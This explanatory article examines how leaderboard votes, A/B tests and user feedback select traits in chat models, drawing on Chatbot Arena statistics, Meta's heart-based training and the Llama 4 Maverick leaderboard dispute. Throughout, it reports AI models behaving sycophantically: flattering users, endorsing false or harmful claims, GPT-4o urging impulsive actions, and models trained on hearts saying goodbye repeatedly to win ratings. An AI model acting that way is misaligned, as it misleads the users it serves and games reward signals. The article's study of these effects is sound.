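# How leaderboards, engagement metrics and A/B tests select the traits of chat models

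## How do votes, A/B tests and user feedback shape a chat model?

A chat model is a large language model, a program that writes text one fragment at a time, that a developer has trained to hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Developers release new versions every few months or faster, and each time they have to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. They can check a model's answers in areas such as arithmetic and programming, but most of what people ask a chatbot has no checkable answer. So developers also look at which of two replies users vote for, whether they click a thumbs-up, and whether they come back the next day.

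When a developer uses scores from votes, A/B tests or user feedback to choose among model versions or reinforce some behaviors over others, traits that correlate with higher scores become more common. These can include traits everybody wants, such as clear and correct answers, but flattery can also raise scores. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model days after release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

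### From base model to chat model

Training begins with a base model, which has learned to predict the next fragment of text from an enormous body of writing. A base model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a better one, and OpenAI describes this process in two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, the developer's software gives each reply a score, called a reward signal, and an update to the model makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

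OpenAI combines several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules of behavior, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals, because a reply that gains on one can lose on another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports weights from Meta, which runs the chatbot Meta AI. The baseline model was trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Two variants kept those weights and added a third signal, the predicted chance that a user would put a heart on the reply, with a weight of 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

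Users cannot rate all the replies a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, a reward model, to predict the ratings. Meta trained its reward model for helpfulness on pairs of replies that expert raters had compared, and its reward model for hearts on a million real exchanges with Meta AI. Users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so Han and colleagues added examples with hearts until these made up a tenth of the training set. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to raise the predicted rating, which improves users' actual ratings only to the extent that the predictions are accurate.

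### Where user preference comes in

Developers train chat models on user preferences and choose which candidate to release by testing for those preferences. After release, users' choices in the market determine which models last.

The hearts at Meta are training data. Other user signals can also be used for training, such as thumbs up or down, the mood of the user's next message, whether the conversation continues, and whether the person returns the next day. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, the share of users who come back within a given period. New users whose first-day rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are only correlations. People who already like a product will both click hearts and return to it.

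Before a release, a developer usually has several candidate models with different reward weights or data mixes, and some of the testing happens in public. Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena) is a website where people compare two anonymous models and vote. Companies can enter unreleased models there under codenames, and according to Arena's *FAQ* the votes can "directly influence which models move forward". In 2025, LMArena claimed that votes had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. The company has an interest in that claim because it sells evaluations to the same developers, but they do keep entering their models. LMArena also gives developers a share of the votes, so the test supplies training data as well.

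Developers can reject a candidate model before any user tries it. Han and colleagues compared the reward model's predictions for ten past versions of Meta's chat model with the change in the rate of hearts once real users had each version, and found a correlation of 0.95. They propose blocking any release with a worse predicted score, alongside separate checks for accuracy and safety.

The market works more slowly, and its effects are harder to see in data. People stop using models that disappoint them, and developers retire models that too few people use. Price, habit and default settings also affect market share, so nobody can infer from it that users like a particular trait. Users' standards keep rising, though, so a developer that doesn't improve its model will seem to be getting worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million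 blind votes on Chatbot Arena, all between models that did not change from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. It also rose among the same voters, so changes in who was voting cannot fully explain the increase.

### Pairwise votes and the Bradley-Terry model

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and sees two replies side by side. The visitor can vote for either reply, a tie, or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because it is hard to hold so many strangers to one grading standard. The results of Chen and colleagues support this reasoning. In 2024, the absolute verdicts became more negative, but the stronger model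 of a pair kept winning the same share of the decisive votes.

To get from votes to a ranking, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their Arena scores, here *a* and *b*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400))

The 400 and the 10 are conventions from chess ratings, and they appear in the Arena code that *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reprints. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes, because 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) is about 0.64. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 20-point lead gives 53%.

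The site's software uses the formula to find the set of scores that would make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. When Arena moved to this method, two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released three months apart scored 1201 and 1152, with the older version ahead. A 49-point lead corresponds to winning about 57 votes in 100. *Arena-Rank*, the leaderboard code that LMArena later published, still fits the same statistical model.

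The scores are relative. Adding 500 to every one of them would change no prediction, and a large lead does not show that either model's replies were good. Small preferences can have a large effect, since a trait that moves a model from 50 wins in 100 to 53 raises its score by 20 points. The score also combines every reason a person might have for a vote, including a correct answer, a friendly tone and a tidy layout. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, adds measures of length and formatting to the formula to separate some of these effects. On a conference poster for the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". That is a defensible goal for a consumer product, but a vote can record only how satisfied the voter was at the time, based on what they could notice.

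### What an A/B test can and cannot measure

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the groups on metrics it chooses. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the version, which makes the test much better evidence of cause than comparing this month's users with last month's. OpenAI ran an A/B test on the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, and the results looked good.

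In Meta's test of its three versions, Han and colleagues assigned users at random and collected at least a million prompts for each version. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the aggressive one. The absolute effect is tiny. The rate went from 0.100% of replies to 0.110% and 0.128%, so the larger gain is 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, and only a company with enormous traffic could have detected it. The evidence for the smaller gain is also weaker than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval starts just above zero and is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues randomized users but treated every prompt as an independent draw, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The 28% gain has a much larger margin above zero.

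Meta can't learn from either number whether the replies got better. An A/B test measures only what the company counts, and only while the test runs. If one version gives worse advice and users find out months later or never, the two groups look alike in the data, or the worse version wins because its advice was more pleasant to read. Adding long-term metrics helps somewhat, but Han and colleagues warn that a signal such as retention can be much harder for a reward model to predict than hearts.

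### Sycophancy, and scores that rise without quality

Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Agreeing with a user who is right does not count, and neither does kindness to someone in distress. The difference is often hard to tell from outside, and researchers tend to study a narrower behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts only cases where a user states or implies a false belief and the model endorses it, which can be checked against an answer key. This excludes praise for a mediocre poem and approval of a rash decision, though both are closer to what GPT-4o's users encountered in April 2025.

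Votes, hearts and thumbs are proxies for quality. They are useful because good replies tend to earn them, but training also increases whatever else earns them. Meta's users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. Training on hearts raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user had typed something unclear. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that hearts went up "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

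The goodbyes were the conspicuous failure, but they cannot account for most of the 28% gain in hearts. If "bye" doubles a reply's chance of a heart, then raising the share of such replies from 0.7% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total. Most of the rest presumably came from the more positive, "bubbly" tone that Han and colleagues noticed when they read the replies, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Unlike the endless goodbyes, which were clearly a fault, the warmer tone is open to debate. The fall in helpfulness suggests that users lost something, but it is only a reward model's estimate.

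Shapira and colleagues measured agreement with false beliefs more directly. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored all the replies with publicly available reward models, which predict human preference. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the correcting replies scored higher on the rest. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. This selection amplified whichever tendency the score already favored. As the number of replies grew, the winner was more often sycophantic on questions where the score favored agreement, and less often on the others.

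Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that this bias arises because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer replies that share it. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, as on Chatbot Arena or with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat app. Hired raters usually judge replies to prompts that somebody else wrote. The conjecture has not yet been tested.

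### How a weak correlation adds up

In this example with invented numbers, a developer has ten candidates for its next model, which differ in their score with users and slightly in a trait such as eagerness to praise. Both the score and the trait follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between them is 0.2, too weak to spot by eye among ten models. The developer releases the candidate with the highest score, without looking at the trait or intending to select for it. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the released model's eagerness to praise will lie on average 0.2 × 1.54, or about 0.31, standard deviations above the mean.

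Suppose the developer then repeats the process, each time building ten new candidates from the last winner, with fresh variation of the same size, and choosing again. After five rounds, the expected rise is about 1.5 standard deviations. The number of rounds matters more than the number of candidates, since a single choice among fifty would have given a rise of only about 0.45.

Luck strongly affects how any one line of models turns out. With these numbers, the random scatter after five rounds is about 2.2 standard deviations, which is larger than the drift, and roughly one line in four would end up less eager to praise than it began. Across many developers and rounds, the luck tends to cancel out, leaving the drift. The example also leaves out anything that would counteract the drift. A developer who tests for the trait and rejects the worst candidates can cancel it, and the correlation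 could shrink or change sign once users tire of praise. At a correlation of −0.2, the same five rounds would reduce the trait by as much as they raised it here.

The bell curves are a convenience. Shapira and colleagues prove a version without them for the case where a model writes N replies and the highest-scoring one wins. Let U be a reply's rank by score among everything the model might have written, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The change in how often a trait appears is then exactly

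N × Cov(trait, U^(N−1))

and the same algebra holds if the candidates are whole models. Selection in effect multiplies a reply's chances by N × U^(N−1). With ten replies, one from the very top has its chances multiplied by 10, and one from the middle by about 0.02. They find much the same for reinforcement learning, where training multiplies the old probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In both cases the top of the range dominates once selection is strong, so a trait that lowers the score on average can still spread if it is common among the few replies that score highest.

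## What do voters on Chatbot Arena reward?

Chatbot Arena voters don't give reasons for their votes, so researchers have to compare winning and losing replies to find out which traits raise a model's score. Among the style features they have measured, length matters most. Voters also prefer a cheerful tone to a flat one, and when a prompt contains a claim by the user, they pick the more validating reply somewhat more often than the other. The evidence is weaker on whether they still do so when the user is wrong, which is the important question for sycophancy.

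### Length, layout and tone

In the summer of 2024 some of the site's rankings looked odd. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, stood among much larger ones, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people who used them expected. Li and colleagues suspected that presentation was part of the reason. In August they added four features of style to the vote model: the length of a reply in tokens (the fragments in which a model reads and writes text) and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The chance that the left-hand reply wins is then

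P(left wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The β terms are the strengths of the two models, on a scale where one unit equals about 174 points of Arena score. Each z measures how far the two replies differ in one feature of style. Its γ, which is the same for all models, measures how strongly that difference goes with winning. The software estimates every β and γ together from the votes.

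For length, z is the difference between the two replies' token counts divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for more between short replies, with a z of 0.33 for replies of 20 and 40 tokens but only about 0.02 for replies of 500 and 520. If a model wins mainly when it writes more than its opponent, the length term accounts for those wins and the model's β falls.

Length affected votes much more than headings, lists or bold type did. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o.

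In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues also examined emojis and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and sorted the chatbot's tone into one of five classes from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the user's side. Very positive replies (enthusiastic and highly encouraging) beat neutral replies 64% of the time, negative replies 78% of the time and positive replies 55% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

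Tone matters much less than length in the regression. The coefficient for length is 0.238. For a very positive tone it is 0.029, about the same as for headings, and for a neutral tone it is −0.026. Emojis have a coefficient of −0.004, so there is no sign that they help. In an otherwise even contest, a one-unit increase in the length feature raises the chance of winning to about 56%, while the same increase in the very positive feature raises it to only 50.7%.

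The 64% win rate is high despite the small coefficient because win rates are simple counts. Newer models tend to write more expressively than older ones and are often better in other ways too, so a cheerful reply can win for reasons unrelated to its tone. The regression controls for each model's strength, as well as for length and formatting. When Chen, Chiang and colleagues left out length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, so about a third of the apparent effect of tone comes from cheerful replies also being longer or more heavily formatted. With all the features included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

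These are correlations, and they do not show that padding a reply or brightening its tone would win votes. A reply may be longer because it contains more information or step-by-step reasoning, and voters may be rewarding that content. If so, correcting for length removes credit the model earned. Similarly, a reply may sound more upbeat because it solves the problem. Li and colleagues named randomized trials as a next step. Such a trial could show voters longer and shorter versions of the same answer, with everything else unchanged.

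### Do voters prefer agreement?

Tone is a poor measure of sycophancy, because a cheerful reply can still disagree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement instead. It defines agreement as inappropriate when a reply endorses a user's claim, preference or self-image that it should have corrected, qualified or challenged.

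Their grader is a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the main analysis. It first lists the claims in the user's message and labels each one as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then rates how the reply treats each claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation, with neutral treatment in between. This rating is the reply's agreeability score. Fixed rules combine the label with the rating to flag any reply that fails to challenge a claim that needs it. They separately flag a strong challenge to a valid claim as inappropriate pushback.

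Three of the researchers labeled 299 replies by hand to check the grader, which matched their majority verdict on 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a reply that the majority considered acceptable, so its results probably overstate how common inappropriate agreement is. This matters less when comparing two replies, since the same strictness applies to both.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 12,759 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena and 18,060 from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies as if they had written the request themselves. In the third dataset, Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose one of four replies, and pairing each chosen reply with the three rejected ones gave 32,891 pairs.

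| Dataset | Preferred reply more validating | Equal | Preferred reply less validating | Agreeability margin | Share won by the more validating reply where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

The last column follows from the others. On Chatbot Arena, the more validating reply won 28.4 pairs for every 19.8 it lost, and 28.4/(28.4 + 19.8) is about 59%. HH-RLHF has the same figure, so its margin is larger only because fewer of its pairs had equal scores.

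If a model always gave the more validating reply when the two differed in validation, and won half of the equal pairs, it would win about 54% of the votes on prompts with a claim, which corresponds to 30 points of Arena score. The real advantage is probably smaller, because many prompts contain no claim and the margins are plain counts that don't control for length, correctness or model strength. If stronger models are also more validating, some of the 59% is due to their strength.

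Much of the preference for validating replies is also harmless. On valid factual claims, where the validating reply is correct, the Arena margin is +14.2%. When exactly one of two Arena replies was flagged for inappropriate agreement, it won 55% of the time (10.9 pairs against 8.8). When exactly one was flagged for inappropriate pushback, it lost 74% of the time (6.3 against 2.2). Voters therefore punished inappropriate pushback more consistently than they rewarded inappropriate agreement. Training on such votes could still make a model more sycophantic, because a model that cannot tell sound claims from unsound ones can avoid the penalty by challenging fewer of both.

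Moral and personal disputes look worse. A user might say that a negligent landlord deserves a campaign of fake reviews. On invalid claims of this kind, the margin is +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment. The Arena figure is one of many that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report, and they include any based on more than 100 pairs. If this one is based on only slightly more than 100, its 95% uncertainty is about 14 points either way, which would still leave the margin above zero. The Arena margin also rises with the harm that wrongly agreeing could do, from 7.8% at low stakes to 16.3% at high stakes, whereas in HH-RLHF it falls from 12.5% to 2.9%.

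The user's attitude also matters. When Arena users signaled that they wanted validation or considered the matter settled, the margin was +21.8% on valid claims and +18.8% on contested ones. When they invited criticism and their claim was invalid, the margin was −3.5%, meaning they were, if anything, slightly more likely to vote for the reply that challenged them.

The overall Arena margin changes little with the choice of grader, at +10.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and +9.2% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But any two of the three graders agreed on which reply was more validating, or that the two were equal, in only 54–61% of pairs of replies, which is a good reason to trust the totals more than any single cell.

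All nine researchers did this work at Meta, which trains chat models on human preferences and so has an interest in the finding that such data mostly do not teach flattery. Three of them also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best results. They have published their code, and their tables include the unfavorable result for moral claims on Chatbot Arena. They conclude that the data weaken the theory that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer agreement. This seems right for factual claims, but votes on moral claims still fit the theory on Chatbot Arena, though not in the data collected in other ways.

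### Earlier studies of preference data

The theory goes back largely to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then used a logistic regression, the same kind of formula that Arena uses for style, to estimate how much each feature counted. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the human choices that were not used to fit it. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so the 23 labels captured most of what could be predicted.

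No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, and truthfulness also raised the chance of winning. An advantage of up to six points, with the other features held fixed, is of the same order as the advantage implied by the 59% in the raw Meta counts. But the two figures measure different things, since a reply can validate a feeling without matching a belief.

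Sharma and colleagues also found that selecting replies more strongly with the preference model behind Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. The assistants they tested, from Claude 1.3 to GPT-4, are outdated. The dataset is still used, and the later study by Meta researchers found a modest preference for validation in it too.

Both studies depend on the user having made a claim. Requests for personal advice often contain only an assumption, such as that a coworker is "difficult". *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured whether replies protect the user's self-image. On open-ended advice questions, eight models offered emotional validation in an average of 76% of replies, compared with 22% for human advisers. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for the advisers.

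They then applied the measure to 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more hedged, indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept a dubious premise or to recommend coping when the situation called for action. The extended version, published in 2026 as *ELEPHANT*, again reports that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences it found between preferred and rejected replies, across four datasets, as significant but small.

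The models are much more sycophantic than these small differences would suggest. Given the two sides of the same moral conflict, the models in *ELEPHANT* told both parties in 48% of cases that they were not in the wrong. Either training has amplified a weak preference, or much of the behavior has another cause.

### Who votes, and on what prompts?

The difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment could come from the voters, the prompts or the instructions. Visitors to Arena judge replies to their own prompts and pick whichever they like, while annotators for Community Alignment worked on a project designed to study diverse values. The topics also differ. Among examples with a claim, 18% in Arena involve moral or interpersonal matters, compared with 30% in Community Alignment, and 10% involve the user's view of themselves, compared with 37%. Arena scores therefore include relatively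 few votes on conversations where flattery is most likely to do harm.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply. In these datasets, the gap on invalid moral claims is larger on Arena (+23.4%) than among Anthropic's crowdworkers (+3.4%), as they expected, but the overall share is 59% in both. The comparison is a weak test because the crowdworkers were told to judge as if the request were their own.

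A single ranking also hides disagreement between voters. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used a public set of 2023 Arena votes from 13,383 users. They computed a personal ranking of the models for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared it with the ranking from everybody's votes. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, the chess system that updates a score after every contest.

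Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a global leaderboard is "actively misleading" for most users, but their data don't support so strong a claim. Bradley-Terry and Elo were applied to the same votes from the same people, so the gap between 0.04 and 0.43 comes from the methods, not from differences in taste. These users entered 59 different prompts on average, and with two models per vote, each of the 20 models appeared about six times per user. Bradley-Terry estimates are unstable on so few votes because a model that won all its contests has no finite best estimate, whereas Elo moves each score only a little at a time from a common starting point. To separate taste from noise, one could repeatedly draw 59 votes at random from the whole pool and see how well the resulting rankings match the global one. If they match no better than the personal rankings do, the data contain no evidence of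 different tastes.

Some of the disagreement is probably real. The same researchers predicted each person's ratings from the topics and writing style of their prompts. With Elo ratings, the error was 35% lower than when they predicted the average ratings for everybody, and with Bradley-Terry ratings it was 12% lower. But they measured this on only 18 people and had tuned the predictor on the same 18, which makes the improvement look larger than it is.

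They described the voters only by their prompts, which ranged from formal academic questions to blunt fragments, and had no data on age, country or occupation. The 115 voters are less than 1% of the users in the dataset and were selected for being the most active. We don't know how much the preference for validation varies between voters. If a minority accounts for most of the preference, the average margin of +8.6% would describe few voters well, but the leaderboard would still reward a validating model.

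### Agreement that does not come from votes

If voters' preference for agreement is modest, something else must explain part of the sycophancy in finished models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for another cause in earlier stages of training. They used three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released a copy from every stage. They tested whether each copy abandons a correct answer when the user objects, echoes the user's opinions, and protects the user's self-image.

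After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it was after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase was in Tülu 3, which echoed users' opinions in 84.8% of cases before preference training and 92.0% after.

This is strong evidence about those three models, and it shifts some of the responsibility from users to the developers who choose the training examples. It is weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, whose developers can draw on feedback from millions of users. It also doesn't show where the sycophancy in the fine-tuning examples came from. Existing chat models write many of these examples, and if preference training had already made those models sycophantic, a new model could learn sycophancy by imitating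 them.

A developer can also introduce sycophancy through an automated judge, a language model that scores replies in place of people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that they expected to push a judge toward sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote grading instructions for each value. Its prompt never mentioned sycophancy, but under the instructions for "supportiveness", the judge had to penalize replies that "challenge the user's position". Each value also had an opposite set of instructions that played it down.

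The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on each set. Their method, GRPO, has the model write several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, and those trained to suppress it in 36.9%. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.9%. Emphasis led to more inappropriate agreement than suppression for all 20 values, and the gap was still growing when training ended. It was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. For 20 values picked at random, the rate was sometimes higher with emphasis and sometimes with suppression. The experiment shows that a well-meant instruction can have this effect in one small model, but not how often it happens in practice.

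The largest effect in the Meta study appeared after training, when a model received information about the user. Many chatbots keep a profile of each user and add it to the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models up to 3,298 messages, each written to get the model to validate a false, harmful or distorted claim by an invented person. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the profile raised agreement by less, between 1.8 and 3.9 points.

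Adding a profile changed the rate of inappropriate agreement far less than switching models did. Without a profile, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, with the Claude models at the low end and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. Another Claude model wrote the test messages, which may have made them easier for the Claude models being tested to recognize. Still, such a wide range on the same messages suggests that developers' training choices matter a great deal. The effect of profiles is probably smaller than 7 points in everyday use, as the researchers expect, because real profiles are less complete than invented ones and real users do not write their messages to fit them.

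## How do developers tune and pick models for a leaderboard?

Developers can see what voters reward as easily as researchers can, so a developer that wants a higher place on Chatbot Arena can train a model to write the replies that win votes. It can also enter many versions of a model and release the one with the best score. In early 2025 Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for the site and tested 27 private versions there. The resulting dispute produced much of the public evidence on both practices.

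### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Maverick on the first weekend of April 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A model with nearly the same name ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that Meta promoted heavily. People who downloaded Maverick soon found it weaker than that rank suggested. By April 7, when The Decoder (2025) covered their complaints, Meta had acknowledged that the leaderboard entry was an "experimental chat version", not the released model.

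LMArena, the company behind the site, responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles (a battle is one vote between two replies). In these battles, the model wrote long, heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its rules. It then had the same voters judge the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

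Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. He attributed their uneven quality to hosting services that had not finished setting them up. Neither point explains the gap on Chatbot Arena, where voters had judged two different models. Mark Zuckerberg was more direct a few weeks later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison reprinted on his blog. He said it had been "relatively easy for our team to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick" that could reach the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He added that Meta would rely less on leaderboards and more on what users of its own products ask for and choose, which still selects models by user preference but uses Meta's customers instead of Arena's voters.

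The fall to 32nd place doesn't mean the released model was bad. The Decoder pointed out that many score differences were marginal, and that Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below an older model, Qwen 2.5. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the released version 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time on an index that combines results from many standard tests.

Meta has not published how it tuned the model, so it is harder to say what it changed to win the extra votes. When LMArena corrected the ranking for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped only from second place to fifth. If the correction works as well for this model as for others, length and formatting explain only a small part of the gap to 32nd place. The rest would have to come from tone, better answers to the kind of question people ask on the site, or something nobody has measured.

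### How much can a developer gain by picking the best score?

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published weeks after the Maverick affair, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Chatbot Arena of favoring a few large developers. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected some 5,800 random battles from the live site in the first three months of 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, plus another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after it came to think its own model was appearing too rarely.

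LMArena's first reply was that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This stops a company from advertising the score of an unreleased model, but the company can still see all its models' scores before choosing which to release. Singh and colleagues did not see the private scores, so outsiders don't know whether Meta chose its highest-scoring model.

Even if all 27 versions had been the same model, picking the top scorer would have raised the reported score. Suppose each copy has a true score of 1300 and receives about 1,200 decisive votes against opponents of similar strength. The standard error of an Arena score is roughly 347/√n points for n votes, or about 10 points here. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the top copy would score about 1320, 20 points above its true score, by chance alone.

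Adding more copies raises the expected inflation only slightly, to about 23 points with 54 copies. Collecting four times as many votes for each copy would halve the standard error and cut the inflation to 10 points.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is correct, since each score had a 95% margin of about 20 points either way. But with margins this wide, a developer who can keep the higher of two scores gains about 6 points on average from luck alone.

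The two sides disagree about how large the gain can get. LMArena estimates about 11 points for a company that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives a standard error of 6.3 points for 3,000 votes and an expected gain of about 14 points, or slightly less once ties are counted. LMArena's figure is therefore credible if the versions are equally strong.

The estimates in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are much higher and don't agree with each other. Its summary of the simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena correctly replied that the gain depends on the spread of the simulated scores, which Singh and colleagues chose. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance alone produces after a few thousand votes.

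Real candidates do differ, though. Let *t* be the standard deviation of their true scores and *s* the standard error of each measured score. With 27 candidates, the winner's measured score lies on average

2.0 × √(t² + s²)

points above the candidates' mean. A fraction t²/(t² + s²) of that gain is real, and the rest is luck. If *t* is 20 and *s* is 10, the winner appears to be about 45 points better than the average candidate. About 36 of those points are a real advantage with voters, and about 9 will disappear when new people vote.

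LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models. This is a fair defense of the 36 points if "best" means most popular with the site's visitors. A candidate may have gained those points through better answers or through length and flattery, and more votes wouldn't reveal which. Finished candidates can differ noticeably. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of Cohere's larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that both looked good on internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so some of it is probably real.

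The top model on a leaderboard may not be the best one, even when nobody tests models in private. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) studied rankings based on test accuracy by redrawing the test questions at random, and found that the model in first place was truly the best at most 58% of the time. It reports the same instability in a simulated Chatbot Arena.

### Training on data from the site

Picking the copy of a model that scored highest by chance inflates the score without changing the model, so the gain will disappear as new votes come in. Training on data from the leaderboard changes how the model writes, so that gain will remain.

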